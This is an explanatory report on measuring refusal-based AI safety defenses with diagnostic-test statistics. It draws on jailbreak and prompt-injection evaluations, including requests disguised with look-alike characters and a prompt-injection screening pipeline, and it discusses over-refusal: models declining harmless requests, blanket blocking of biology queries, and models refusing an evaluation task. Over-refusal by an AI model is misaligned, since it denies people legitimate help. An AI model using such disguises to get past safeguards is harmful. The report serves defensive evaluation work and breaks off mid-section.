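# What diagnostic test accuracy standards imply for evaluating refusal-based safety defenses

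## Refusal-based defenses and the terms of diagnostic testing

A refusal-based defense protects an AI system against misuse by declining, blocking or diverting requests that it classes as harmful. Developers build these defenses around large language models because a model that helps an engineer secure a network can also help an intruder break into it. The defense can make two kinds of error: blocking legitimate requests and letting harmful ones through. A medical test can likewise flag healthy patients or miss sick ones. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy gave medicine the terms "specificity" and "sensitivity" for these two kinds of error in 1947, and medical researchers have since learned a good deal about how a test can perform better in a study than in a clinic. Much, though not all, of what they learned also applies to refusal-based defenses.

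Harmful and harmless requests are hard to sort because they often look alike. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes misuse detection on Google's language model, notes that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), about one of the company's most capable models, gives a similar example from biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against.

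### Where a system can refuse

The innermost defense is the model itself. After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests, so a refusal is text the model writes. A refusal can also be partial. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a form of training that aims for a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. A model trained this way may explain in general terms how a class of attack works but leave out the steps.

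Other defenses are outside the model. A guard model is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request first and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the system returns a stock refusal, and the main model never receives the request. Llama Guard and WildGuard are widely used examples. A classifier can also check the answer, either before the user sees it or while the main model is still generating it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer.

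Recent systems blur that division. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. They also arranged classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a second classifier that uses more, roughly as a clinic follows a quick screening test with a more expensive confirmatory test. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This rate counts harmful and harmless requests together, so it sets an upper limit on false alarms but doesn't show how many there were.

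A fourth kind of defense monitors a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token (a word or a piece of one), rather than the text of the request or answer. A small classifier called a probe can learn to recognize misuse from these activations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe scores every token, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. It also adds little overhead because it reuses computation that Beam has already done. With the probe running on one additional GPU, output throughput fell by 0.6% at 64 concurrent users.

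Developers usually combine several of these defenses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models with safety training, activation classifiers that can intervene during generation on the two larger models, and scans that block unsafe outputs in certain conversations. An alarm does not always lead to a refusal. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, the system hands the request to a less capable model, Opus 5, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Evaluators therefore have to say whether their figures describe the whole system or one layer of it. OpenAI's card, for example, reports a test against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) run without the full set of production safeguards, so the results describe only the models' safety training.

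### The two-by-two table

Suppose an evaluator sends a defended system 1,000 requests that experts have already classified as harmful and 1,000 that they have classified as harmless. The counts below are hypothetical. A refusal is a "positive" result, just as a medical test is positive when it reports the disease.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| System refuses | 900 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) |
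| System answers | 100 (false negatives) | 950 (true negatives) |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the defense stops, here 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it lets through, here 950 / 1,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 50 / 1,000, or 5%.

A whole system's false positive rate is called its over-refusal rate, but a single component's false positive rate can differ from it. If a guard model blocked 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and the main model refused another 20, the guard's false positive rate would be 3% and the system's over-refusal rate would be 5%. Definitions of over-refusal also vary. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals of safe prompts as well as full ones, which can only raise the rate.

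Each of these rates is calculated within one column of the table, so the evaluator's choice to use equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts does not affect it. That choice does affect rates calculated along a row, such as the share of refusals that were correct (900 of 950, or about 95%). This figure does not carry over to real traffic, where far less than half of prompts are harmful.

The number that safety evaluations most often report is missing from the table. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful answer from the defended system. It is tempting to read it off as one minus sensitivity, which would give 10%. But 100 harmful requests got an answer, and an answer is not yet a harmful answer. The model may have misunderstood the question, got the chemistry wrong, or replied so vaguely that nobody could use the result. Say that 60 of the 100 answers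 contained real harmful help. The attack success rate is then 60 / 1,000, or 6%. In general,

attack success rate = (1 − sensitivity) × (share of unrefused harmful requests that get a harmful answer),

or 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 in the example, provided that no refusal itself contains harmful help. Wang and colleagues build the distinction into their definitions. In their scheme an attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and a judge also finds the response harmful, and they measure the share of attacks that pass the guardrail as a separate quantity.

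The gap can be very wide when the test covers only a guard model, because the main model behind the guard may refuse whatever the guard lets through. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests in a form that a text-only guard could not read. The guard blocked none of them, so its sensitivity was zero and one minus sensitivity was 100%. The attack success rate was 4% with the guard and 6% without it, so nearly all of the apparent protection came from the main model.

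A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular component. When Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% without their probe to 0.56% with it. The probe caught about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is a strong result. But the 0.56% also reflects how seldom the attacks succeeded without it. The same probe on a more compliant model could catch the same proportion and still leave a much higher success rate.

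### Medical terms and their AI counterparts

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, provides the standard definitions. The index test is the test under evaluation, and the target condition is what it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and it should be called a "gold standard" only if it is error-free. The table lists these terms with their AI equivalents and an example of each from one real evaluation.

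| Medical term | AI counterpart | In the study by Alfano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Request or exchange | A chunk of a recorded agent session |
| Disease (target condition) | A request that the stated policy says the system should not answer | Harmful content under a cybersecurity policy |
| Index test | The defense, or a named component of it | The activation probe |
| Reference standard | Expert labels, or the verdict of a judge (a language model that labels cases) | Labels from a language-model judge |
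| Clinic population | The stream of traffic that the defense will meet in use | A held-out set of agent sessions |

The unit to count is less obvious for requests than for patients, since harm can sit in one message, in a single action by an AI agent, or only in a conversation as a whole. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks when they set it to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The sensitivity is measured over chunks and the false positive limit over whole sessions, so the two figures can't go in the same two-by-two table as they stand.

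The clinic population matters because, as Bossuyt and colleagues stress, a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the kind of patients tested. Similarly, a defense that scores well on crude requests for malware may do much worse on requests that read like ordinary security work.

### A system that refuses everything

A program that returns the same refusal to every message puts all 1,000 harmful requests in the top row of the table. Its sensitivity is 100% and its attack success rate is zero, compared with 6% in the worked example. It also puts all 1,000 harmless requests in the top row, so its specificity is zero and it is useless. An evaluator who sent only harmful requests would have only the left-hand column of the table and would rank this program first. Sending more harmful requests or using a better judge of the answers would not correct the ranking.

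Models can come close to this. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful and harmless requests in the same way, swapping letters for look-alike characters and placing the text in a template that announced the encoding. The open model Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. Another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A score based only on disguised harmful requests would put Llama eight points ahead, even though Qwen still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and Llama no longer did.

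They propose measuring the "harm gap", which is sensitivity (the refusal rate on harmful requests) minus the false positive rate (the refusal rate on harmless ones). The gap is 0 points for Llama under one disguise, 61 for Qwen, and 85 for the system in the worked example. Any system that refuses everything or answers everything also scores 0. The experiment was small, with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 100 requests per condition, and Llama kept a gap of 18 points under a different disguise. It shows that the failure occurs and that a score based only on harmful requests hides it, but not how common the failure is among larger models.

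Refusing nearly everything can also be a deliberate policy. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic also describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block out of caution, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These are defensible choices about which error is worse, but readers can evaluate them only if they know both how often harmful requests are caught and how often harmless ones are blocked. The biology announcement gives a figure for the drop in fallbacks but none for detection, stating only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful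 content.

More often, reports omit the refusal rate for harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that a new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no refusal rate on harmless security work alongside those figures. The rise could mean that Astra recognizes attacks better, or that it refuses more of everything that sounds like hacking. Both are probably true, since OpenAI expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. In its later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims both safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones, a combination that a model could not achieve by refusing everything.

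Medicine addressed the same problem with reporting standards, chiefly STARD. Under STARD, every study of a test's accuracy should report the full cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard. Reviewers then use an appraisal tool, QUADAS, to judge whether a study's design could have biased its figures and whether those figures apply to the patients in question.

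## Deciding which requests are harmful

A defense with a sensitivity of 90% stopped 90% of the requests labeled harmful. If the labels are wrong, the figure is wrong too, and testing more requests will not fix it. Evaluators therefore have to say what they count as harmful (the target condition) and how they decided whether each request met that definition (the reference standard).

A usable definition of the target condition specifies the policy that prohibits a request and the unit that labelers judge, such as a single message or a request together with its answer. The reference standard is the full labeling procedure, including who or what assigns the labels, what they can see, and how they settle disagreements. Describing it only as "expert labels" is too vague, because an expert who reads only the request can reach a different verdict from one who also reads the answer.

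*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels on prompts with labels on complete exchanges, using 42,000 prompt-response pairs. The two kinds of label agree only weakly, mainly because models often respond safely to prompts labeled malicious. Of 509 prompts on which models failed, only 18 drew a harmful response from all seven models tested. A label on an exchange therefore depends partly on which model answered. Such labels are suitable for evaluating an output classifier, but not a guard model that must classify the prompt before there is a response.

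### Why harmfulness is harder to pin down than a disease

Whether a request is harmful depends on a written policy, unlike whether a patient has a tumor, which doctors may dispute but hospital rules don't determine. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese-language safety benchmark by dividing an internal policy into 269 "risk points" and writing test queries for each. Under their rules, a faithful translation of harmful text is an unsafe answer unless it serves a purpose such as criticism or content moderation. Another developer could reasonably allow the translation, and the same exchange would then count as harmless. Yang and colleagues keep the policy private, so outsiders can recompute the benchmark's scores but can't check the labels against the policy.

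Harm can also depend on what the user intends, which the text may not reveal. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, point out that people hide malicious requests inside fiction or role-play, while harmless prompts can contain alarming words. The researchers asked annotators to read each prompt, write one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, and then label the prompt. These sentences record the annotators' reasoning, but the annotators still have to guess the intent of a user they don't know.

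Dual use, where the same information serves both legitimate and harmful ends, limits a defense's accuracy in a way that better guessing cannot overcome. Suppose 100 people send an identical question about how a piece of malware avoids detection. Ninety-five are defending a network and five are planning to break into one. A defense that has only the text must answer all 100 or refuse all 100. If the evaluator labels each request by the sender's real intent, the defense scores either 0% sensitivity with a 0% false positive rate or 100% sensitivity with a 100% false positive rate. If the evaluator labels by policy, all 100 requests get the same label and the defense can classify every one correctly. But following the policy then means either helping five intruders or turning away 95 defenders. An accuracy study can measure how well a defense follows a policy, but it cannot show whether the policy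 draws the line in the right place.

### How often labelers disagree

Researchers usually report agreement between labelers as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people independently check 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent for defects. The two agreed on 90%, but because defects were rare, they would have agreed on 74% by chance, so kappa was only 0.61.

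The table lists kappas for safety labels from Ferrao and colleagues and from three benchmarks. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people, *IndicSafe* (2026) covers South Asian languages, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that retrieve documents before answering.

| Source | Labeled items | Labelers compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts chosen as difficult | Humans | 0.55 |
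| *DisaBench* | Model responses | Humans | 0.31 on average (0.10 to 0.72) |
| *IndicSafe* | Harmful instructions | GPT-4o and humans | 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe* | Ambiguous prompts | GPT-4o and humans | 0.56 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Model answers | Three automated judges, in pairs | 0.47 to 0.66 |

These figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Ferrao and colleagues, for instance, kept only prompts that a classifier had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. But defenses are likely to differ on borderline prompts. In that study, the new human labels matched the source dataset's original labels on 72% of the prompts, so a guard model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would score 72% against the original ones.

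How evaluators handle disputed items also changes the results. In *DisaBench*, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. The harm rate was 17.5% when those pairs were left out and 23.6% when a fifth rater decided them.

Judges can flag similar shares of answers and still disagree about which ones to flag. The three judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers on average, but their pairwise kappas show that they often flagged different answers. Matching one human annotator does not prove that a judge is accurate either, because annotators also disagree. On a set of 1,050 pairs in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, one annotator marked 161 as harmful, another marked 103, and the judge marked 163. Whether the judge appears to flag about the right number or about 60% too many depends on which annotator supplies the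 reference standard. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of model annotators also gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Human labels are slow and expensive, so many evaluations rely on a judge, whose errors distort the measured performance of the defense. For example, a judge might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and be used to evaluate a defense that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the judge labels 900 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones as harmful. The defense refused only 900 of those 1,000, so its sensitivity appears to be 90%. The distortion is far worse when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the judge labels 90 of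 the harmful ones and 990 of the harmless ones as harmful. The defense refused only 90 of those 1,080, so its sensitivity appears to be about 8%.

Epidemiologists face a related problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. A judge's flags come from two sources, harmful items that it catches and harmless items that it flags by mistake:

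observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It flags 90 harmful answers and 270 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 36%. The correction gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%, which is the true rate. The formula corrects rates such as the share of answers that are harmful. Correcting a defense's sensitivity also requires knowing whether the defense and the judge make mistakes on the same requests.

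Evaluators rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity and must estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that humans have labeled too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first posted in November 2025, give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

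[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate among n judged items, t is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration set. Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term. With an observed rate of 30% and the judge from the example above, an evaluator needs about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points, however many items the judge has scored.

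With that many human labels, it may be better to drop the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on test items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, the most favorable case. At a true rate of 5%, closer to what a strong defense should allow, both must exceed about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

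### A safety gain that changed with the judge

The correction can be tried on real figures from a clinical study. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) gave medical questions, many with important details removed, to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model answered 300 items twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a cautious prompt that told it to list the evidence present and missing, decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it was not. An answer counted as unsafe if it was definitive despite insufficient or contradictory evidence and neither stated its uncertainty nor asked for what was missing. The cautious prompt is therefore a kind of refusal-based defense, though against overconfidence instead of misuse.

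The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled 49.3% of answers unsafe with the ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the cautious one, a reduction of 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 27.7). When Afrasyab had Claude Sonnet 5 score the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points. Among the 3,534 answers that both judges scored across the whole study, GPT-5.4-nano alone labeled 1,147 unsafe and Sonnet alone labeled 15, and the kappa between the two judges was 0.19.

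To find out which judge was more accurate, Afrasyab treated the judge as an index test and physicians as the reference standard, following principles from STARD-AI, a version of STARD for artificial intelligence. Three physicians rated answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' labels. They could rate 66 answers from a set chosen to include more unsafe ones, and the majority rated six of the 66 unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 1.00, but with only six unsafe answers the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 1.00. It had also flagged 27 of the 60 safe answers, a specificity of 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67).

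Another set included 46 ratable answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46. Human reference standards need checking too. Afrasyab discarded the third physician's ratings of that set because this reviewer had called 87.8% of its answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical written reasons for most of them.

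The cautious prompt did change the models' behavior, and the judge was not simply rewarding headings such as "evidence missing". When Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to a definitive answer, the judge called 79.8% of answers unsafe, compared with 22.9% for the cautious prompt on the same items. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not its size.

It also reduced the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on 330 paired cases with complete information, where a diagnosis was possible. The share of answers that declined or deferred rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The safety measure does not capture this loss because it counts an unnecessary refusal to diagnose as safe. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These drops average about 19 points, so the overall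 drop of 30 depends heavily on Gemini. These figures are also provisional, because a single judge scored the diagnoses and no clinician checked its work.

### What a negative rate reveals

Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the physicians' estimates gives, for the ordinary prompt,

(0.493 + 0.55 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.043 / 0.55, or about 8%.

For the cautious prompt it gives

(0.247 + 0.55 − 1) / (1.00 + 0.55 − 1) = −0.203 / 0.55, or about −37%.

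The share of unsafe answers cannot be negative. A judge with a specificity of 0.55 flags 45% of safe answers, so it should have flagged at least 45% of the cautious answers even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 24.7%, so its specificity on those answers must have been at least 0.75. Sampling error in the physicians' sample does not fully explain the negative result, because even a specificity of 0.67, the top of the confidence interval, gives an estimated unsafe share of −12%.

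The judge's accuracy in the physicians' sample did not carry over to the cautious answers. By design, that sample overrepresented incomplete questions, and it included answers from models told to commit to a diagnosis. An answer that asks for a missing blood test is probably easier to recognize as safe than a confident diagnosis that is justified. Accuracy also varied by model. The judge flagged only 12% of Grok's answers to the ordinary prompt, so its false positive rate on them cannot have been close to 45%.

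The 8% for the ordinary prompt relies on the same borrowed specificity, so looking plausible is no reason to trust it more. With 60 safe and six unsafe answers for calibration, the interval from Lee and colleagues runs from 0% to about 36%. Their method also sets negative values to zero, so a report that followed it would print "0%" for the cautious prompt and hide the negative value, which is a warning sign. Evaluators should report the raw value as well. Better evidence that the judge's rates are far too high comes from a set of 120 answers balanced across models and prompts, of which the physicians called 6.7% unsafe and the judge 44%.

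The same failure can reverse a comparison between two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points. Correcting both scores with one shared estimate of the judge's accuracy put Gemma behind by 33 points with one judge and by 22 with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The first judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than chance, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model. The questions tested correctness, not harm, but an evaluator who compares two defenses with one calibrated judge takes the same risk.

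An alternative is prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on a human-labeled sample from its observed rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on human preferences between chatbots, with 10% of the data labeled for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly uninformative, while a tuned form of prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. However, Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate differs between the calibration sample and the test data. Rogan-Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, which they evidently did not in the clinical study. The safest course is to draw a new random sample for human labeling from each defense and each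 condition being compared.

Correcting the observed rate doesn't help when the automated check flags nothing, because the formula then returns zero or less. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, Zhang, Wang and Lei found 23 defects by hand, while the automated gate reported no failures. The gate responded only to crashes and failed hard-coded checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores.

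### Verification and incorporation bias

Reviewers of real traffic often read little beyond what a classifier flagged. This creates verification bias, which arises when the index test's result determines which cases reviewers check against the reference standard. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers find that 300 of the 500 are harmful. If they stop there, they know only about harmful requests the classifier caught, so its sensitivity looks near-perfect. Suppose they then read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests and find two harmful ones. At that rate of 0.2%, the classifier missed about 199 harmful requests among the 99,500 it didn't flag.

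| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 199 | 99,301 | 99,500 |

The corrected sensitivity is 300 / 499, or about 60%, but this estimate rests on only two cases. The 95% interval for 2 in 1,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, which puts sensitivity between 30% and 93%. Only reading more unflagged requests can narrow that range, which is tedious because nearly all of them are harmless.

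*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges used in jailbreak research, involved a similar choice. An automatic judge first screened the responses, and humans labeled only the 6,642 that it had marked harmful. They found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. This is strong evidence that the screening judge raised many false alarms, but we can't tell how many harmful responses it missed, because humans didn't label the ones it had passed. The audit then tested four other judges on the human-labeled responses and found accuracy close to chance. The HarmBench classifier's lowest accuracy on any one model's responses was 45%, in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. But the screening had already removed the plain refusals that any judge should get right, so these judges would probably do better on an unfiltered set.

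Incorporation bias arises when the index test helps produce the reference standard. In the extreme case, an evaluator labels requests with the same model that serves as the guard, and the guard scores 100% whatever its real accuracy. Yang and colleagues came closer to this problem than a fully human-labeled study would, because three language models proposed the labels for their 37,660 exchanges and a fourth reviewed the cases they disagreed on. Safety experts then inspected 20% of the unanimous cases and larger shares of the rest, and their verdicts overrode the models', so most unanimous labels come from models alone. The seven guard models under test did not label any of the data, which avoids direct incorporation, but one of the labeling models, GPT-5.5, could not be tested fairly against the same labels.

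Separate models can still make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports several types of harmful request on which its judges nearly all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with the human labels. If a guard model shared such errors with the labeling models, its mistakes would be scored as correct.

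## What counts as a refusal, and which component produced it

Readers can learn little from a sensitivity of 90% unless they know what the evaluator tested, even if every request was labeled correctly. A full definition of the index test names the component or combination of components, gives the version, and lists the responses that count as positive.

The model version matters because companies change the models they host. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to pick out toxins among protein sequences. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 78% of the toxins on which it gave a verdict, but an earlier measurement had put DeepSeek's sensitivity at 0%. The team did not release the individual results behind the earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell what changed.

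### Outcomes that are neither refusals nor answers

Medical tests often give results that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) separates uninterpretable results, such as a blurred scan, from intermediate ones, which fall between positive and negative. For a refusal-based defense, a crash or an empty reply is uninterpretable, while a partial answer or a referral to a human is closer to an intermediate result.

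Dropping inconclusive cases usually makes a test look better, because the remaining cases are easier. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) covers heart scans in which 78 of 285 blood vessels could not be evaluated. Excluding those vessels gave an accuracy of 87% and a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of 56%. Including them lowered these figures to 66% and 27%.

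The simplest remedy is a table with six cells instead of four, which gives inconclusive results their own row. Stahlmann and colleagues also describe "test yield", the share of cases in which the test gives a definite result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter method, "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. The resulting figures are better read as a pessimistic bound than as a best estimate. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalyzed 26 heart-scan studies. A statistical model that allowed for the unreadable scans gave results close to those from leaving them out, while intention to diagnose gave lower ones.

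Partial answers show how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model trained to give safe partial answers receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with these hypothetical results:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 700 | 30 |
| Partial answer | 200 | 120 |
| Full answer | 100 | 850 |

Counting partial answers as refusals gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 15%. Counting them as answers gives 70% and 3%. A developer could also report 90% and 3% by counting partial answers as refusals when the request is harmful and as answers when it is harmless. This can be legitimate, because a partial answer can prevent harm and still satisfy an honest user. But the developer would have to check whether the 200 partial answers to harmful requests leaked help, and whether the 120 to harmless requests gave users what they needed. An intention-to-diagnose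 analysis counts partial answers as answers when the request is harmful and as refusals when it is harmless, which gives 70% and 15%.

A fallback, such as Fable 5's switch to Opus 5, also needs its own row, because the user does get an answer.

### One run with two false positive rates

Referral to a human can change the figures even more. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defense, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. CASCADE is meant for models that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It screens for prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It can allow each text, deny it, or refer it to a person.

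The test set had 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the pipeline once without and once with its optional review model, a small Llama 3 model that rechecks some of the referred texts.

| Outcome | Malicious, no review model | Harmless, no review model | Malicious, with review model | Harmless, with review model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 28 | 23 | 1,471 | 72 |
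| Referred to a human | 3,269 | 155 | 1,826 | 106 |
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 182 | 1,343 |

The pipeline run without the review model has a sensitivity of 94.77% and a false positive rate of 11.70% if referrals count as positives, but 0.80% and 1.51% if only denials count. The pipeline blocked 28 of 3,479 attacks on its own and sent 68.5% of all texts to a human, so its test yield was 31.5%. Reporting only the first pair of figures would wrongly suggest that it blocks nearly every attack.

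Adding the review model left the first pair of figures unchanged. It turned 1,492 referrals into denials, which cut the human queue to 38.6% of texts and raised the denial-only figures to 42.28% and 4.73%. It also reduced throughput from 83.6 requests per second to 1.2. The review model classified 90 of the referred texts as not malicious, but a pipeline rule kept all 90 in the queue. Acting on those classifications would have let through 57 harmless texts and 33 malicious ones.

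The protection users would get depends on the accuracy of the human reviewers, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not measure, so neither way of counting shows it. If reviewers judged 90% of each kind of text correctly, the pipeline without the review model would have a sensitivity of (28 + 0.9 × 3,269) / 3,479, or 85%, and a false positive rate of (23 + 0.1 × 155) / 1,521, or 2.5%.

The 68.5% referral rate reflects a test set that was about 70% malicious. The pipeline referred 94% of malicious texts and 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, if only 1% of texts were malicious, it would refer about 11% of them all, or about 11,000 human reviews for every 100,000 requests. The ten-item reporting checklist that came out of the audit includes both the full outcome counts and the referral rate.

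### How the test set moved both error rates

The construction of the test set also inflated CASCADE's results. In 3,281 of the 5,000 texts, a fixed frame imitating a tool exchange surrounds another text. Harmless texts always got the same neutral frame, while malicious texts got one of four frames that contained attack wording. A rule that checked only the frame would catch 73% of the malicious texts with no false positives. CASCADE's standalone rule engine, which has 93 patterns, caught 61% with a false positive rate of 6%.

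Nearly every framed text also appeared in the test set without its frame, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the pipeline's decisions on both versions. Here a referral counts as a flag.

| Text | Pairs | Flagged without the frame | Flagged with the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 747 | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious | 2,493 | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The frame raised sensitivity and lowered the false positive rate. With more framed texts in the test set, CASCADE would have scored higher without any change to its code. On the 1,255 distinct texts without frames, sensitivity was 85.8% and the false positive rate was 21.1%, nearly double the headline rate.

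Even those figures are probably optimistic. The developers tuned CASCADE on the same 5,000 texts, and 73% of the stored examples that its similarity check uses also appear in the test set. Among unframed malicious texts, the pipeline caught 92% of those that matched a stored example and 83% of those that didn't. The overlap may not have caused this difference, but it makes the test set a poor guide to performance on new attacks.

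### When a model declines the evaluation task

A model under test can also refuse to do the task. BioFirewall is a rule-based screen for genome-editing plans, and Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tested whether a language model could do part of this screening. They gave three Claude models 844 protein sequences, including 482 safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless controls. Sonnet 5 declined to judge 399 of the stand-ins and 136 of the controls, while Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 and 24, respectively.

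The table gives sensitivity, then the false positive rate, for three ways of counting those refusals. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

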